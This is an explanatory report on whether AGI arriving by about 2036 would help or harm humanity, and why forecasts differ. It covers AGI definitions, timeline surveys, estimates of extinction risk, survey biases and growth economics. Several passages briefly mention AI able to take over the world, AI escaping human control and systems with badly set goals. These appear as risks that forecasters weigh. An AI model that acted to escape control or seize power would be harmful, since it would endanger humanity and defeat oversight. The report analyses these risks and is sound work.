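# Would AGI within a decade be good or bad for humanity, and why are forecasts of its impact so uncertain?

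## What does it mean to ask whether AGI would be good or bad for humanity?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled people at most cognitive work. Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 while writing about fully automated military production, and the researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it around 2002. Several companies now say they aim to build AGI. Their best-known products are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can hold a conversation, write software or work through a long task with little supervision. Superintelligence usually means an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every cognitive field.

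People disagree about whether AGI would leave humanity better or worse off if it arrived by about 2036, partly because they mean different things by the term. Some picture a very capable office assistant, and others a machine that makes human labour unnecessary. People who picture the same machine can still disagree because they compare it with different alternatives or give different weight to the worst case.

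### What counts as AGI

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives one of the more exact definitions of AGI. It reports one round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments). LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

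A system that outperformed nine in ten lawyers, programmers and accountants but ran a school badly would fail this test. So would a highly capable system that cost six times as much as the people it replaced, or one that its developer kept for internal use. Excluding internal systems is a problem for anyone worried about harm, because a company could gain a great deal of power from a system it never sold.

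The surveys behind AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* use a different standard, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Those tasks include plumbing and surgery as well as desk work. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has been asking researchers who publish at leading AI venues about HLMI since 2016.

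At the other end, some people think AGI is already here. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, says that 22.3% of the 103 AI researchers polled by the outlet Cybernews in October 2026 held that AGI exists. Cybernews had defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. This definition doesn't require a system to handle every occupation and sets no cost limit, so the result is not very surprising, though the sample is small.

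Under the Cybernews definition, asking whether AGI would be good is close to asking how present-day AI is working out. Under LEAP's, the question is about a world where an employer can replace nearly any desk worker with a system that does the job better than most people, perhaps at a higher cost than the worker. If HLMI existed, human workers would have no cost advantage in any task. The stricter the definition, the larger the possible gains, and the greater the damage if people lose control of such systems or a few owners keep the proceeds.

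In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, imagined an AI that becomes extraordinarily intelligent inside a data centre. He compared it to the brightest graduate anyone has ever met, who would be the best applicant for any entry-level post but a poor choice to run Apple. Senior work draws on experience of particular organisations, on trust, and on having lived through a few business cycles. Ord guesses that an AI might take anywhere from six months to 20 years to acquire all this, depending on the job. Many copies could shorten the wait by pooling what they learn, but they could not experience events that have not happened yet. If he is right, an AI could surpass every living mathematician and still fail LEAP's test for AGI.

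### Four choices inside "net positive"

The net effect of AGI is all its benefits minus all its harms, measured against what would have happened otherwise. That alternative, called the baseline, could be a world that never builds AGI or one that builds it later. Suppose AGI arrives in 2035 and quickly produces a cure for a disease that kills a million people a year. If the baseline is a world that never builds AGI and finds the cure in 2085, AGI has saved 50 million lives. If the baseline is a world where AGI arrives and produces the cure in 2045, it has saved 10 million. The harms also depend on the baseline. Compared with AGI in 2045, a danger that would be just as great with the later AGI mostly cancels out, but one that ten more years of safety research would have removed counts fully against the earlier date. Both baselines also include further medical progress and the risks from pandemics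 and nuclear weapons, since these would continue without AGI.

A conditional forecast predicts one event on the assumption that another has happened. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a known flaw in such forecasts, which is that they need not show what causes what, even though people usually want to know that. For example, someone asked how rich the world will be in 2050 if AGI arrives by 2036 might give a high figure partly because AGI is more likely to arrive early in a world that has stayed peaceful and kept investing. Reading that figure as the effect of AGI would credit AGI with prosperity that the peace had produced.

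The answer also depends on whom we count. LEAP's panellists judged AI's overall impact on the United States, so a respondent could answer "positive" while expecting heavy losses in countries that sell office services to American firms. A group can also gain overall while most of its members lose. If one person in a group of ten gains 100 and the other nine lose 5 each, the group gains 55 in total.

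The period matters for similar reasons. LEAP's question covered the next 20 years, which would include a painful decade for office workers but exclude a catastrophe in year 25 and any benefits that take a century to build up.

The remaining choice is between the median outcome and the expected one. The median is the middle of the range of possibilities. The expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Take a gamble with a 90% chance of a gain of 10 and a 10% chance of a loss of 200. The median outcome is a gain of 10, and anyone who had to bet on "good" or "bad" should bet on "good". The expected value is

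0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = 9 − 20 = −11,

so on average the gamble is a bad one. It breaks even only if the chance of the loss falls to about 4.8%. Real respondents hold views of this shape: in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports, nearly half of those who thought good outcomes likelier than bad ones still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones. Whether such a person counts as an optimist depends on which of the two measures one uses, and on how bad "extremely bad" is.

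How bad human extinction would be depends on a question in moral philosophy. On the person-affecting view, what matters is the welfare of people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone decides. On the impersonal view, the welfare of possible future people counts too, including people whose existence depends on present choices. An invented case shows how the two views can reach opposite conclusions. Suppose AGI has a 90% chance of giving each of 8 billion living people 20 extra years of life, and a 10% chance of killing them all, with each losing 40 years. The average person gains 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 40 = 14 years in expectation, so a person-affecting view favours going ahead. Suppose also that, if humanity survives, 100 billion more people will be born later and live 70 years each. A 10% chance that none of them ever lives means an expected loss of 700 billion years of life, against the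 112 billion that the living gain, so the impersonal view strongly opposes going ahead. But if humanity were likely to die out from some other cause and AGI could prevent it, those same future people would count heavily in AGI's favour.

### What current systems can do

By late 2026, AI systems do a lot of skilled work, but their performance is uneven. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of AI performance on more than 6,000 text-based job tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the AI success rate rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Such text-based tasks are only part of most jobs. The research nonprofit METR measures the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. At 80% success,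 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026, up from a best of an hour and a half a few weeks earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Astral Codex Ten reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions. In *AI #196*, the newsletter writer thezvi reported in late November that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. This is one commentator's account of a very large claim, though the proof he describes is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. However, Ord told Wiblin in July that he expects at least one blatant error per hour of conversation with a frontier model, plus others that a non-specialist would miss. In *AI #197*, thezvi found GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest frontier model in early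 December, more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways.

### When AGI might arrive

The most dramatic recent forecasts followed a METR report of 5 November 2026. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell exactly how much.

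Five days later the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, revised its dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's figures to mean that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it was historically. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. Unless someone deliberately slows development, they now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers with no AI. This is narrower than AGI, but it could bring AGI closer if automated research speeds up everything else. They also forecast AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is a stricter test than AGI.

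The table compares that forecast with others. The HLMI date comes from Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian business news site that covered the latest AI Impacts results.

| Who | What has to exist | When asked | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028, absent a deliberate slowdown |
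| Researchers polled by Cybernews (Playtech) | AI at the level of a well-trained person on a wide range of tasks | October 2026 | 22.3% say now, 24.3% within two years, 19.4% in three to five years |
| Toby Ord (Wiblin) | AI able to take over the world, with science moving at twice its former speed | July 2026 | 50% by 2038 |
| AI researchers (Portfolio) | HLMI | December 2024 | 50% by 2042 |
| LEAP superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most LEAP panellists agree that AGI exists | April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
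| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | Most LEAP panellists agree that AGI exists | April–May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, median 2050, 75% by 2065 |

LEAP's dates are easy to misread, because they assume that AGI arrives before 2100 at all. Multiplying the 80% by the 25% gives roughly a one-in-five chance by 2039, and somewhat less by 2036. (Medians from separate questions do not strictly multiply, but the result should be about right.)

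As defined, HLMI is a much harder test than LEAP's AGI, yet its date is eight years earlier, so the spread in dates must partly reflect who answers and how the question is worded. In the same AI Impacts survey, a question about when machines could take over all occupations produced a date of 2098. Medians also hide a lot of disagreement within each group. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that a quarter of LEAP's experts in 2025 gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%.

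The later dates also call for some care because of when the answers were collected. The LEAP answers predate METR's report by about six months, and the HLMI answers are nearly two years old. The HLMI date has moved closer with each survey, from 2061 in 2016 to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. Some of these respondents would probably give earlier years today.

The AI Futures Project could still be wrong. Lifland and colleagues use several methods to arrive at 2027 or 2028, including a straight-line projection of recent progress and an extrapolation of how much of Anthropic's research work AI already does. But most of these methods rely on METR's estimate or on figures that AI companies and their staff report about themselves, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Lifland and colleagues also warn of possible modelling errors, but doubt that these would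 overturn the main conclusion. thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, welcomes the shift towards earlier dates but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline scenario when it is only a possibility. Ord, speaking before the METR report, thought that AI improving itself would probably not cause an explosion in capabilities, though he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

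LEAP's experts imply a chance of somewhat less than one in five that AGI will arrive by 2036, on their demanding test. The AI Impacts researchers and Ord both put even odds a few years later, so their chances for 2036 are below half, though Ord's is probably not far below. The AI Futures Project's figure would be well above half if neither governments nor the companies slow the work down.

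## What do AI researchers, forecasters and the public expect?

In three surveys since 2023, between 56% and 68% of AI experts expected AI to do more good than harm. Many also see a real chance of catastrophe. The American public is much less hopeful than the experts.

### AI researchers

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. In the survey's most quoted question, it asked how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. According to Portfolio, the organisers emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% (2,052 people) replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed those they had invited by mistake.

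Across the survey's three wordings of the extinction question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The commentator Richard Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter gave 1% or less, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. One of his readers replied that a 2% risk and a 17% risk call for much the same response, which is to cut the risk by a few orders of magnitude. That seems right for someone deciding whether to fund safety research, but the difference could change a decision about whether to build AGI at all.

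Respondents also give probabilities for five possible long-run impacts of HLMI on humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", such as human extinction. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the median answers from the first round, in 2016, as 20% for extremely good, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad. (These add up to 80% because each median was calculated separately.) By 2023 the survey had grown from 352 respondents to 2,778. In that round, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad, and 48% of that group (the worried optimists mentioned earlier) also gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%.

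The 2024 respondents worried more about familiar harms than about machines escaping control. Portfolio reports that 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, and 77% in large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% reported the same level of concern about dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools, authoritarian control and rising inequality. The figure was 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

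Most of them (72%) wanted more safety research, but they disagreed about speed. When asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may well have shifted during 2026, but the two surveys are weak evidence of a trend because their samples and questions differed.

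### LEAP's experts and superforecasters

LEAP's experts include AI scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers and economists. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) puts the public group at around 1,400 people and describes them as especially engaged.

Many of the questions put to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel refer to scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the average expert gives the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which leaves about half for something in between.

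This summary probably misreports the answers, as one reader objected. Wladawsky-Berger describes the 23% as a share of LEAP's panellists. If so, the experts were predicting how many panellists would eventually choose the rapid scenario as the best description of events. An expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The figure would then measure how much disagreement experts expect in 2030 and give very little indication of how likely they think rapid progress is.

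Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked its panel what overall effect AI would have on the United States over the next 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public chose "somewhat positive" or "very positive". Superforecasters were the most hopeful group, which is notable because they have no obvious professional stake in AI. However, their figure comes from a fairly small group, since only 264 experts and superforecasters combined completed both this survey and the first one, in mid-2025.

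The more specific answers were less uniformly cheerful:

| Expected effect of AI on people | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| Worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

On difficult decisions, 58.3% of experts expected people to improve. Only 36.9% of the public agreed, and 39% thought that people would get worse.

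LEAP also asks how important AI will be by 2040, using a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is a technology of the epoch, comparable to the rise of humans. Experts on average gave Level 8 a 35% chance, Level 9 a 24% chance and Level 10 an 11% chance. Superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%. In total, experts gave a 70% chance and superforecasters a 65.5% chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity did.

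Among people who answered both times, these ratings rose on average over nine months, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. Most individuals (74%) stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The scale measures the size of an effect, not whether it is good, so a forecaster who expected AI to ruin civilisation by 2040 would also choose a high number.

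### The public

LEAP's figure of 42.0% for the public is far above what other pollsters have found. In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, also asked about AI's effect on the United States over 20 years, and 56% of AI experts and 17% of American adults expected a positive effect. The two surveys' expert figures nearly match, but their public figures are 25 points apart. A more likely explanation than a change in opinion is that people who agree to fill in long surveys about AI are unusually interested in it, though opinion could have become more positive in a year.

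*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found less optimism in both groups, with 33% of AI practitioners and 10% of the public holding favourable views of AI's long-term impact. It found no area of life in which a majority of either group expected AI to be beneficial overall. Pew's experts, by contrast, were mostly positive about AI's effects on medical care and the economy. The share of AI professionals who are optimistic depends on which professionals a survey reaches, but all three surveys found a gap in optimism between professionals and the public.

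The public also expects less progress in AI than experts do. Portfolio notes that LEAP's public group predicted slower progress than its experts on 71% of questions. For example, the public's median forecast was that generative AI would assist 10% of American working hours in 2030, while the experts' was 18%. The experts expect much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies.

In October 2025, the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,770 American adults about AI for Yahoo News. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% said it was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for humans to control. Among respondents who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful.

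That 53% doesn't show that the public is five times as worried as the researchers, whose median was 10%, because the 53% is a share of people and the 10% is a probability. "Somewhat likely" could mean 60% to one respondent and 10% to another, so a researcher who gave 10% might have ticked the same box. The 53% is also hard to square with the public's modest ratings of AI's importance, since a technology that destroyed humanity would surely deserve a Level 10. This mismatch may be partly because different people answered the two surveys and YouGov's question does not appear to have set a date, but some respondents were probably expressing general unease more than making a forecast.

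### How much depends on who answers

Survey results can depend enormously on who chooses to take part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience of an event at Harvard answered a version of AI Impacts' extinction question. The table compares their answers with those of AI researchers and attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a gathering of leading figures in AI safety and existential risk research.

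| Who answered | Number of answers | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | part of a sample of 1,580 | 10% | 18.3% |
| AI-safety leaders, February 2026 | 59 | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | not compared here | between 40% and 60% | 50.5% |

The safety leaders' question covered only the period before 2100, which should, if anything, have lowered their answers. These leaders know the arguments better than most AI researchers, but many of them chose their careers because they already thought the danger was large, so their answers represent the views of the AI safety field rather than expert opinion in general. The Harvard audience had less expertise and gave even higher numbers.

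The researchers' median in the table doubled between 2023 and 2024, but their mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small increase in concern can move the median from 5% to 10%.

Self-selection could also explain the researchers' figure, since about nine in ten of those invited in 2024 did not reply. Katja Grace explains the precautions against this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which mostly concerns the 2023 round. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The organisers paid respondents, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. The best check is to look at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was 5%, the same as for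 the whole sample. Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest.

Those checks make it unlikely that safety enthusiasts produced the 2023 median. They are less reassuring about the 2024 one, because the response rate had fallen from 15% to 10%. In a discussion of an earlier AI Impacts survey, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggested a way to see how much bias could matter, which is to suppose that worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the others. Let p be the true share of invited researchers who put the risk at 10% or more. Their share of the replies would then be

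3p / (3p + (1 − p)).

In 2024 that share was 51%, which gives a p of about 26%. Under this rather severe assumption, the true median would fall below 10%, but about a quarter of the researchers would still put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more.

Random error matters more in small polls such as the Cybernews one. Even if the pollster picks people at random, chance can move a result near 50% by almost ten points in either direction.

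The choice of questions also matters. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the 2023 survey with effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on AI as an existential threat, and relays the criticism that asking about extinction in this way encourages people to take the idea seriously. There is some support for this in another survey, cited by Portfolio, of more than 4,000 AI researchers. Only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write whatever they liked. This appears to be the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues that Grace criticises for its 4% response rate. The two results can both be right, since a person may think extinction has a 10% chance of happening eventually and still name misinformation as a main concern because it is already here.

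The influence of employers' interests is harder to assess. People who earn their living from AI have a reason to believe that it does good, which may explain part of the gap between experts and the public. But the AI Impacts survey probably reaches too few researchers at the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. Staff at those companies also differ in how optimistic they are. SmarterArticles describes a senior safety researcher at one of the two largest AI companies who in September 2026 put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above one in ten. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned that month and wrote that neither was acting responsibly. Employees who harm their careers by warning of danger are unlikely to be doing it to benefit their employers, but the views of a few outspoken people don't show what their colleagues think.

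### How "probably good" fits with a 10% chance of catastrophe

A hypothetical researcher might give HLMI a 25% chance of being extremely good for humanity, 40% of being good on balance, 15% of being neutral, 10% of being bad on balance and 10% of being extremely bad. She thinks good outcomes are more than three times as likely as bad ones. If she had to give LEAP a single verdict on the next 20 years, she would probably choose "somewhat positive" or "very positive", and her answer would not show that she also saw a 10% chance of extinction or something like it. Another panellist who put that chance at one in a million might give the same answer. LEAP's 57.5% and AI Impacts' 10% are therefore compatible, but neither can be used in place of the other.

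Forecasts like hers also include a guess about what governments will do. Another of Hanania's readers points out that some optimists may expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI, in which case their low estimates of risk are no argument against regulation. A researcher who gives 5% because she expects strict rules may be just as worried about unregulated AI as one who gives 20% and expects none. The Harvard survey partly avoided this problem by including the word "unimpeded" in its question, which may be one reason its audience gave such high figures, along with the self-selection and the later date.

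## How much good could AGI do?

The main argument that AGI would bring large benefits is that low-cost intellectual work would probably speed up science and make people richer and healthier. Economists disagree greatly about the size of the effect. Some expect AI to add less than a tenth of a percentage point to yearly growth, while others have built models in which growth accelerates without limit.

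### From cheap thinking to faster progress

Suppose a laboratory employs 20 scientists to develop a better battery, and their salaries limit how many ideas it can pursue. With cheap AGI, the same budget could pay for thousands of AI researchers, who would read the literature, propose materials and plan experiments. Better batteries would arrive sooner and make transport and electricity cheaper. The economy would produce more, and part of the extra income could pay for more computers, laboratories and research. Some of this research would improve AI, so the next round would start with better AI researchers. In medicine, the same process would let people live longer and healthier lives.

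This works only if AI labour is cheap as well as good. Few laboratories would run thousands of copies at the highest price LEAP's definition of AGI allows.

Automation may have driven growth in a similar way for decades. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of the later growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) would not have happened. They attribute this to machines improving faster than people, by at least 3.6 percentage points a year in their main estimate. The evidence is shaky, though, because they asked ChatGPT how quickly tasks had become automated. If the true pace was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap falls to 0.1 points a year.

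The process could run fastest inside AI research, which depends less on the physical world than most sciences do. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks when AI progress would keep accelerating even with no new researchers or computers. AI would have to take over a growing share of research tasks, or the tasks left to humans would slow progress. It would also have to get more research done per unit of computing power, or a fixed stock of computers would be spread too thinly over all those tasks. Recent data suggest that the first condition probably holds and that the second is borderline. Progress became self-sustaining in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but the model ignores possible shortages of computing power for training new systems and running experiments. Even if AI research did accelerate in this way, the immediate result would only be better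 AI, which laboratories, hospitals and factories would still have to put to use.

### A century of medicine in ten years

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made an early and detailed case for optimism in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and thinks at 10 to 100 times human speed. He predicts it would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. This could make nearly all natural infectious diseases reliably preventable and treatable, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, and double the human lifespan to 150 years. In what he calls a dream scenario, developing economies would grow by 20% a year.

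Amodei argues that roughly one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks a shortage of talent holds these discoveries back more than slow experiments do, because the same few researchers often make several of them and many could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so many AIs could work on them in parallel. Amodei guesses that the rate of discovery would rise at least tenfold, but he is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others.

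Amodei admits that he used no rigorous method to produce his list of cures, and he has a commercial interest in people believing it. His evidence that a few researchers make most of the big discoveries may reflect their unusual intelligence, but it may also reflect their having the best equipment and funding, which extra intelligence would not supply.

Amodei wrote that AI this powerful could come as early as 2026. Since then, the most striking advances, such as the reported proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and the faster AI research at Anthropic, have come in fields that don't require waiting for cells to grow. But frontier models were still making blatant errors in July, according to Ord, so probably none of them meets Amodei's description. His medical predictions cover the five to ten years after a model does, so they remain untested.

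### Why slow tasks hold back the whole

Imagine a drug project that takes ten years, of which eight go on reading, thinking and planning and two on waiting for experiments. If AI made the eight years instant, the project would still take two years, so it would be at most five times faster. In general, if a share p of the time becomes k times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / (1 − p + p/k)

times faster. With p at 80%, thinking ten times faster makes the project 3.6 times faster, and thinking a hundred times faster makes it 4.8 times faster. A better AI then adds almost nothing, but halving the waiting time would nearly double the speed again.

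This limit applies to a single project. AI could also run many projects at once, which is how Amodei gets to a tenfold increase, but they would all need laboratories and volunteers. He expects clinical trials to become shorter because much of their time is spent measuring the effects of drugs that barely work. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, which is encouraging for drugs with large and rapid effects. But testing a drug against ageing might take decades unless researchers found a reliable early marker of ageing.

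Construction and institutional change are slow too. A power station takes time to build however good its design, and a hospital that buys an AI system still has to retrain its staff and satisfy its regulator. The need for humans to check AI's work may also slow growth. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the bottleneck to growth is the cost of verifying that work rather than producing it.

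Economists call these slow tasks weak links. Charles Jones, one of the two economists behind the automation estimates above, gives an example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports Jones's point that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, as it has since 1870. This is good evidence that making one kind of task much faster does little for growth, but weaker evidence about AGI, which would take over a far wider range of tasks than any computer so far.

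How much a weak link matters depends on how well other tasks can make up for it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and no amount of one can fully replace another. Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy. Total output would grow by a factor of

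(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. Cognitive work makes up an estimated third of the economy, and making it infinitely productive would raise output by 18% if σ is 0.3, by 50% if it is 0.5, and to more than triple its current level if it is 0.75. The result depends heavily on σ, which nobody can measure for an economy with AGI. The calculation ignores anything the replaced workers might produce in other jobs, so it probably understates the gain.

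### Why growth estimates differ so widely

In the best-known low estimate, the economist Daron Acemoglu concludes that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or less than 1% over a decade (reported in Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026). He reasons that most of the tasks AI can affect either have little value or are ones AI can't yet do reliably. Aghion and Bunel, who make different assumptions about adoption and which tasks are worth automating, get 0.5 to 1.3 points a year. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) notes that Acemoglu deliberately looked no more than ten years ahead and doubted longer-term forecasts of AI's effect on research. His figure is therefore an estimate for AI much like today's, and it is a mistake to quote it as a forecast for AGI.

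Models of explosive growth assume that machines can do essentially everything, including research. A simplified version of Jones and Tonetti's model shows why this matters so much. They assume that

new ideas per year = q × R / Q²,

where Q is the stock of ideas, R is spending on research (a fixed share of output) and q is a constant. Ideas get harder to find as the stock grows. Each time Q doubles, research spending has to rise eightfold to keep Q growing at the same percentage rate.

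In the more cautious version of the model, doubling the stock of ideas makes machines about 17 times as productive at a given task, but makes people only 1.4 times as productive. If machines do every task, output and research spending both rise at least 17-fold. That exceeds the required eightfold increase, so growth accelerates without limit. If some essential tasks always need people, output eventually depends on how fast people improve at those tasks, and growth slows down. With σ at 0.3, infinite productivity on 95% of tasks would make the economy only about 3.6 times larger, because the other 5% would limit output. Jones and Tonetti suggest that such tasks might include running a kindergarten class or comforting a confused patient with dementia.

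The timing depends on how quickly automation spreads. In Jones and Tonetti's baseline, where AI continues historical patterns, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automated as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model would become infinite around 2060. No real economy could do that, so the date is best read as the point where the model stops applying. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even Jones's fastest scenario, which reaches 13% growth by 2040, is too slow. The blogger expects automation to come sooner and growth to reach at least 30% by then, enough to double the economy in less than three years. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

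*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap between high and low estimates largely to AI researchers expecting AGI when most economists do not. That is true of many published estimates, but economists also give fairly modest forecasts when asked to assume extremely capable AI.

### What economists expect if AI progress is rapid

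Karger and colleagues asked for such forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the organisers paid the economists and AI experts $100 an hour. It used three scenarios for AI in 2030, and the slow and rapid ones were much like LEAP's. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a human.

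On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table shows each group's median forecasts of yearly growth in the American economy, with the typical respondent's 10th and 90th percentile forecasts in brackets.

| Group | 2045–49, all things considered | 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid by 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
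| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

An extra percentage point of annual growth makes a large difference over time. The economists' figures imply that the American economy would be 25% larger in 2050 with rapid progress than in their all-things-considered forecast. But the United States has grown at a similar rate before, averaging about 4% a year between 1951 and 1973.

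The economists' most common explanation was slow adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably. Respondents also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought rapid progress could itself cause unrest that would slow growth.

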